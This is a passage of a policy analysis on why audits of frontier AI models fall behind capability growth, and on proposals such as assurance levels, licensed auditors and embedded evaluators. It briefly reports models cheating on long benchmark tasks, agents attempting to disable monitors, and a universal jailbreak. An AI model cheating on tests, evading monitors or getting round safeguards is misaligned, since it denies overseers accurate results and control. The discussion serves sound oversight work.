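| EU enforcement since the first formal questions, with no known test | over 3 months | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| Interval between licensed auditors' reports in the FRONTIER Act | 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| NIST's benchmark guidance since the draft, still not final | 10 months | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Yearly audit, just before the next one | 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
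| DualChem, from partnership to first results | over 18 months | 23 | 5.9 |
| FRONTIER Act, from enactment to the first licensed auditor's report | about 24 months | 64 | 10.8 |

S is the factor by which task length grows, and danger need not grow by the same factor. Suppose breaking into a network takes a skilled person 20 hours. A model whose horizon rises from 10 to 20 hours may go from usually failing to succeeding half the time. A rise from 80 to 160 hours would make much less difference to that network, although S is 2 in both cases. Danger also depends on safeguards, who has the model, and how well potential victims defend themselves.

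Not every finding ages at this rate. A finding that a company fails to log incidents can stay true for years. A test of one fixed version also remains accurate for that version, although better elicitation might reveal something the test missed. The factor shows how far the best models have advanced, which matters if officials apply an old result to a new model.

The doubling time is uncertain, which matters mainly for long delays. Across METR's interval of 104 to 158 days, the factor for a one-year delay ranges from about 5 to 11, while the factor for a one-month delay hardly changes.

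ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out of S, because S compares one horizon with another. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

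The doubling time, D, could also shrink. If progress everywhere sped up by the 1.9 times that METR estimated at Anthropic, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two, and the factor for a one-year delay would rise from 8 to about 52. Public data do not yet show such a change, so this is a possibility to plan for rather than a forecast.

Tests have been timely, but the institutions around them have been slow. A 30-day review takes about three fifths of the median time a model spends in the lead, but the best models' horizon grows by less than a fifth in those 30 days. A yearly audit of capabilities is too slow on either doubling time. Laws and standards are slower still, so they need a quick way to update any references to particular tasks or scores.

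Most of the remaining delay in testing comes from people and faulty equipment. A METR time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In practice, the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks turn out to need repairs, and several people review runs in which the model may have cheated.

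When METR gets a model early and the evaluation goes well, it can add the model to its chart on release day, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.3-Codex took 15 days, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 11 weeks, which is longer than the median leading model stays in the lead.

Checking can be much quicker when a computer can verify the answer. Taylor points to an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and supplied machine-checkable proofs, which anybody can verify in minutes. But no comparable proof exists that a model cannot help somebody make a weapon.

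### How long a test stays useful

METR's chart also had a problem that faster testing could not solve, which was that the tasks were too short. To find a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. If T is the time a person needs for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has roughly this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. That probability is one half when T equals h. Estimating h reliably requires many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails.

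METR's Time Horizon 1.1, a task set introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, only five of which take a person 16 hours or longer. Nearly all the tasks are relatively easy for a model with a 40-hour horizon, so the estimate of its horizon depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape where there is almost no data.

Running the long tasks more often may add little information. METR runs each task six times, but a model often succeeds in all six runs or in none. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Thirty runs on five tasks can therefore provide little more information than five observations. If the model goes from always failing one of those tasks to always passing it, perhaps because METR repaired a fault, its success rate on the longest tasks rises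 by 20 percentage points.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the others. Cheating also adds error. According to Metavert, at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours turned out to be illegitimate on review.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded set "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart seems to have gained no new models until the November update, more than six months later, although several of the most important releases in its history came out in that period.

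Other tests have lasted longer, but seldom by much:

| Test | Introduced | When it lost its use for the best models | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026, when Epoch AI called it saturated | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, with OpenAI's features switched on | 6 months |
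| Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | May 2026, for horizons above 16 hours | 3 months |

These four cases don't establish that benchmarks' useful lives are getting shorter. The reasons for the end dates differ, and SWE-bench Verified failed partly because of faulty tests and leaked answers. ARC-AGI-3 still has headroom with its standard harness. The table also leaves out tests that are still useful, which makes benchmarks in general look shorter-lived than they are.

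Still, building a replacement can take longer than the old test lasted. METR recognised in February that it needed longer tasks and published results from them nine months later. UK AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, which two models then solved in every completed run. If every set of tasks took nine months to build and lasted three, a tester would need three teams working in rotation to avoid gaps.

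Longer tasks also make benchmarks slower to build. To average three people's completion times on a 40-hour task, METR would need 120 hours of skilled work. Some of those people would probably fail, and their attempts would not count towards the average. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised models' estimated horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

AI models cannot yet write tests well enough to solve this problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

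According to OpenAI's internal figures, its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 29 percent of the time when they built environments for training or evaluating models. Even at 29 percent, the agents could save an evaluator some work if rejecting the failures takes less time than building the environment by hand.

Some new tests leave models a lot of room to improve. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark on 2 November that covers 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and hacking. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 percent. The makers plan to update the test every three to six months, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish account of the results. If they keep to that schedule, they could replace tasks before models master them.

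A low top score does not make GDPx ready for government use. Every model scored zero in law, so the law section currently distinguishes between models no better than a saturated test would. Safety filters also lowered some scores, and GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first when hacking, biology and alignment are left out. An auditor interested in dangerous abilities would need to rerun those three fields without the filters.

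Another concern is that fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks. These firms know which tasks are difficult for models, but they could also sell similar tasks to a developer as training data. The score of that developer's model might then rise faster than the model's general ability.

Headroom is therefore the weakest of the three measures for long, realistic tasks, which matter most for hacking and automated research. Testers can still find questions that the best models fail, but they have more trouble producing enough long tasks, with sound scoring and reliable data on how long humans take to complete them, before the next models are released.

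### Which models get tested

Somebody does test the most important public models. If a new model took the lead every seven weeks, there would be seven or eight leaders a year. CAISI's budget would cover roughly 25 evaluations at the cost given earlier, so cost alone doesn't prevent the centre from testing each one.

No single evaluator covers every model. METR says it has limited capacity and can't promise comprehensive coverage. In August its chart still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. When METR does test a model, the developer may control what it can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, as METR notes at the top of that document.

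Audit coverage is much worse for models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models that METR studied between July and October. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that they were better than anything the public had seen. An audit tied to release would have missed all three while they were helping to build their successors. Rodriguez also points out that as each round of development gets faster, there is less time to verify a model before it starts work on the next one.

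METR's study was timely because its researchers were inside Anthropic while the work was going on, and they published within weeks of the newest of these models finishing training. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had crossed one of its own thresholds, the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In November, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

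That range spans the threshold, so the numbers do not show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, according to a comment that TheZvi quotes. Even so, outsiders examined an important claim by a developer within about three months.

They could do so only because Anthropic invited them. Each company still decides what access to give groups like METR, as Mother Jones points out, although Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. No public body is known to have carried out a comparable study at any developer.

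Models with downloadable weights, which testers can run without permission, tend to trail the leading closed models. CAISI estimated in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and GLM-5.2 about six months behind, or four in hacking. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a lag of four to eight months means the best closed models can handle tasks two to four times as long.

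The GDPx results support the same conclusion. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored 5.4 percent and GLM 5.3 scored 2.7 percent, compared with 12 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. However, these scores can't be converted into months, and Opus 5.5 might have scored higher without its filters.

The lag between closed and downloadable models gives governments some extra time. If testers find that a closed model can break into a certain kind of network, they can expect a downloadable model to do the same perhaps four to eight months later. A report that takes 11 weeks would still leave defenders time to prepare, but a yearly audit might not, and a law that takes two years to produce its first audit would not.

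The lag is only an estimate, and it was shortest in hacking, where a warning matters most. Open models also have to be tested before the developer releases the weights, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 narrowly met that deadline.

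## Proposals for audits that keep up

Most of the delay in auditing comes from shortages of staff and access and from slow legislation, and little of it comes from running the tests. Most proposals therefore deal with who does the audits and on what terms. Others would change the tests, and one would slow development until the auditors caught up.

### Stating how much an audit proves

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. At each higher level, auditors get more time and access and take less of what the company says on trust:

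| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and its written reasoning | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, internal documents, staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
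| 3, high | Several years | Full internals, all relevant staff and decisions, constant monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to cheat, compromised chip supplies | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests, confirms that customers get the same model the auditor examined, and asks staff whether they follow the written rules. A level 3 auditor can examine anything, and its certificate stops being valid when something important changes. A level 4 auditor assumes that the company may be actively trying to deceive it, the same assumption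 inspectors make about a country when they verify an arms control treaty.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable immediately and level 2 by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with much larger investments. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's study at Anthropic came close to level 2 in length and access but covered only one subject, so the forecast for level 2 looks somewhat optimistic.

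The cost estimates are very uncertain, but the $390,000 budget for a single pre-deployment evaluation is within the range for level 1. One level 2 audit a year for each of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI would cost at least $5 million, half the centre's appropriation.

The levels make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as proof of safety. They help less with delay, because an audit that lasts months may end after the developer has replaced the model. Level 3 audits would solve this by running continuously, but nobody can provide them yet. Until someone can, level 2 audits are best for things that change slowly, such as how a company decides on releases, and quick level 1 audits are best for new models.

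### Licensed auditors and lenient ones

Under a system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private auditors to check whether developers achieve it. The auditors compete for developers' business and choose their own tests.

This could make audits faster because an auditor can replace a saturated benchmark without waiting for a new law or regulation. Private auditors can also pay higher salaries than a public institute, and several auditors using different methods are less likely to miss the same problems. However, no licensed IVO has yet audited a frontier model, so there is no direct evidence of how well the system works.

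The main danger is that developers will choose lenient auditors, which can happen even if every auditor is honest. Suppose there are five auditors, and each has an 80 percent chance of failing an unsafe developer. An auditor chosen at random would wrongly pass that developer 20 percent of the time. If the developer could consult all five before choosing one, and their judgments were independent, it would find at least one willing to pass it 67 percent of the time.

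The threat of losing a licence deters lenient auditors only if somebody repeats a share of the audits and compares the results. Gujarat could decertify its auditors, but they still reported false results until the trial changed who chose and paid them. To repeat audits, the government would still need good testers of its own, although fewer than if it did every audit itself.

Auditors could also depend too much on a few clients. In other fields, regulators often worry when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, and they want progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026.

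### A clearinghouse and federal research centres

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers no longer choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. It would also use the fees to help new auditors enter the market.

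Funding is an obstacle. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs a viable business model. Of the proposals for organising auditors, central payment and random assignment have the strongest evidence, which comes from the Gujarat trial, although the factories did not fund that trial's central pool.

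Joining would be voluntary, which is a weakness because developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join. The government could encourage them by, for example, buying AI only from members, but a legal requirement would be more reliable.

Political interference is harder to deal with. The Federation favours private auditors under federal oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the same decisions could weaken whoever oversees the clearinghouse, and an administration that disliked a developer could influence which auditor that developer got. Assigning auditors at random and publishing every assignment would make such interference much easier to notice.

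The Federation of American Scientists also wants federally funded research centres to act as outside assessors for the NSA's classified benchmark. The candidates include the centres named earlier and others run by two non-profits, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Federation considers the extra cost manageable.

The procedure would mirror the federal programme that authorises cloud services, which has struggled to keep up with demand, and it could run into the same problem. But far fewer frontier models need review, and assessors could do much of their work without delaying a model by checking the NSA's tasks and harness between reviews. The 30-day window would then matter only for the work that needs the new model.

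### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to its staff and internal systems. This access could reveal problems in models the company never releases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the facts support its argument, since most of the agents involved ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release.

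Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said they should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that in early October both companies still wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic says this does not describe all its talks. It says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose any major redactions.

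Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Faculty would have trouble meeting.

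OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for models that try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
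- **Transluce**, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, which studies models' internal workings, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms for an embedded assessment. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. But OpenAI must approve each team member, decides whether to grant more access, and can redact non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models. This removes much of the public benefit of embedding, although OpenAI's board-level safety committee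 will receive the full report.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

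Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an interview is less useful if the employee fears being fired for it.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides too much of what the assessors examine for the investigation to be truly independent. This is correct, but assessors with limited access can still produce unwelcome findings. The best example so far is METR's study at Anthropic, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes was separate from the new embedded programme. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)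 similarly welcomes the choice of assessors for OpenAI's pilot but insists that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

Evaluators can reduce the host's control by reporting what it refused. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Such a refusal would then count against the company even though no law required it to grant access.

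Reuters reports that one measure under discussion to protect trade secrets would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This could make evaluators scarcer, because a small group like METR would need a separate team for every developer.

### Testing again when something changes

Models do not improve on the fixed schedule of a yearly audit. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing things, such as governance, once or twice a year. New releases, major training runs and serious incidents would each trigger a separate review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes in between. Every certificate would specify the model version, safeguards and form of deployment it covers, and would lapse or be downgraded if these changed substantially.

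A trigger adjusts automatically to the speed of progress. Suppose a developer must have its models tested again once their time horizon has grown by 50 percent since the last audit. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the next test comes after about 2.3 months, but if it doubles every two months, the test comes after about 1.2 months.

But the developer usually knows about a change first, and could divide a large improvement into small ones. Five updates that each lengthen the horizon by 10 percent would together lengthen it by 61 percent, yet none would reach the trigger alone. The rule should therefore compare each new version with the last one that auditors tested. It should also cover the harness, which made such a difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

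No one has agreed on how much a model must change before it needs a new audit. A low threshold could keep auditors busy with trivial updates, so they could use a quick automated test to decide which updates need a full audit. Full audits at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, would catch changes that the quick test missed.

### Test banks that somebody keeps renewing

A held-out test loses its value as models master it or its questions leak. An institute could replace part of the test on a schedule instead of building a new one each time. For a bank the size of DualChem, which has 600 questions, replacing 150 every three months would cost $90,000 a quarter at the $600 per new question assumed earlier, and no question would be more than a year old.

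Replacing questions makes scores harder to compare over time, because a lower score might only mean that the new questions are harder. Statisticians can correct for this if each new version keeps some old questions. The method CAISI uses to combine benchmarks would then put old and new scores on the same scale, so a legal threshold could stay fixed while the questions changed.

An institute could also publish its retired questions so that outsiders could look for wrong answers and unfair scoring. This would partly answer the complaint that nobody can check a secret test, although outsiders could criticize the questions only after officials had used them.

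Long tasks are the weak point of this proposal, because a set of them takes months to build. Several countries' institutes could share the work. However, the tasks would be more likely to leak if more institutes held them, and a fault in a shared test would mislead every government that used it.

### Models that test other models

Automation could relieve the shortage of skilled testers. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how OpenAI and Google already combine automated tests with expert review. In November 2026, Anthropic called for tests that cover whole conversations, because refusals of single prompts may not show how a model behaves in real use. Such tests take people a lot of time, but a second AI model can play the user in thousands of conversations and grade the results.

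The auditor must then trust the grader, which may share the tested model's blind spots, especially if the same company trained both. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, later wrote that the analyses they got from AI agents were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports.

Even a fairly accurate grader can create too much work for people. Suppose 100 out of a million transcripts show serious misbehaviour. A grader that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. One person spending 15 minutes on each alarm would need more than a year to check them all. With a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the checking would take a little over a week.

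Auditors can measure a grader's accuracy by giving it transcripts whose correct grades they already know. OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to disable the monitors. These tests are useful, but simulated incidents cover only the kinds of misbehaviour their designers anticipated.

People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the grader cleared. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent contain a problem. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 do, they would have to read about 30,000 and find nothing wrong. Human checks can therefore confirm that a grader does not miss common problems, but confirming the same for rare problems would take much more work.

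### Making the developer argue that its system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes the argument, and the auditor looks for weak points in it. Engineers already use safety cases in other dangerous fields. Brundage and colleagues include them in their higher assurance levels.

Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model will not make serious cyberattacks much easier. It could cite test results as evidence that the model cannot break into a well-defended network. For GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI's Zero Energy results would seriously weaken that argument. The developer could then argue that safeguards stop ordinary users from using this ability, and an auditor would test the safeguards by trying to bypass them. A universal jailbreak found in six hours, as with GPT-5.5, would be strong evidence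 against the developer's claim.

A safety case requires the developer to fill the gaps in the evidence. When a rule depends on a benchmark, the developer can comply without addressing dangers that the benchmark does not cover. In a safety case, it has to explain why those dangers are small and why its test results apply outside the laboratory. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply in this way.

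The closest published example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines Anthropic's August report on its own risks. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It disagreed with another part of the argument, because it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A single verdict of "low risk" would have hidden that disagreement.

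A long safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Its safety case had missed the danger, and an official review found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe. The best protection against this is an auditor who is paid to find flaws and can see the evidence. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims that a developer can keep its models under control.

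A safety case can also fail because small doubts accumulate. If it depends on three independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is about 86 percent. Auditors should therefore ask how confident the developer is in the whole argument as well as in each part.

### Slowing development to the speed of verification

These proposals are all meant to speed up audits or make them more reliable. Governments or developers could instead slow development, for example by not starting the next large training run until auditors have finished with the current model. This would change the staleness factor by lengthening the doubling time rather than shortening the delay. If horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, a six-month-old result would describe models with about 60 percent of the current horizon, compared with about 35 percent now.

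Amodei called for slower development in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. METR found that Anthropic was itself developing models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which makes a purely voluntary slowdown look less credible. Anthropic can reply that it wants everyone to slow down together, and that slowing down alone would achieve little.

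The competition argument is that a company or country that waits for audits will lose its lead to one that does not. If a developer that releases a new model every six months added a one-month wait for auditors to each cycle, its pace would fall by about 14 percent. A Chinese rival that was four months behind and kept its own pace would need four of these longer cycles, or more than two years, to catch up. But leading models typically stay ahead for only about seven weeks, so an American rival that refused to wait could take the lead during the first pause.

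For modest delays, competition among American companies is the more immediate problem, and Congress could address it by requiring them all to wait the same amount of time. The government already uses export controls to stop releases, but Trump opposes slowing down.

Longer delays would require cooperation with China, because the American lead is only a few months. Each country would want proof that the other was not secretly training a more powerful model. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying such an agreement may require their fourth level of assurance, which they consider infeasible today. Governments could start the necessary research now, since monitoring computing hardware would be useful even if they never agreed to slow down.
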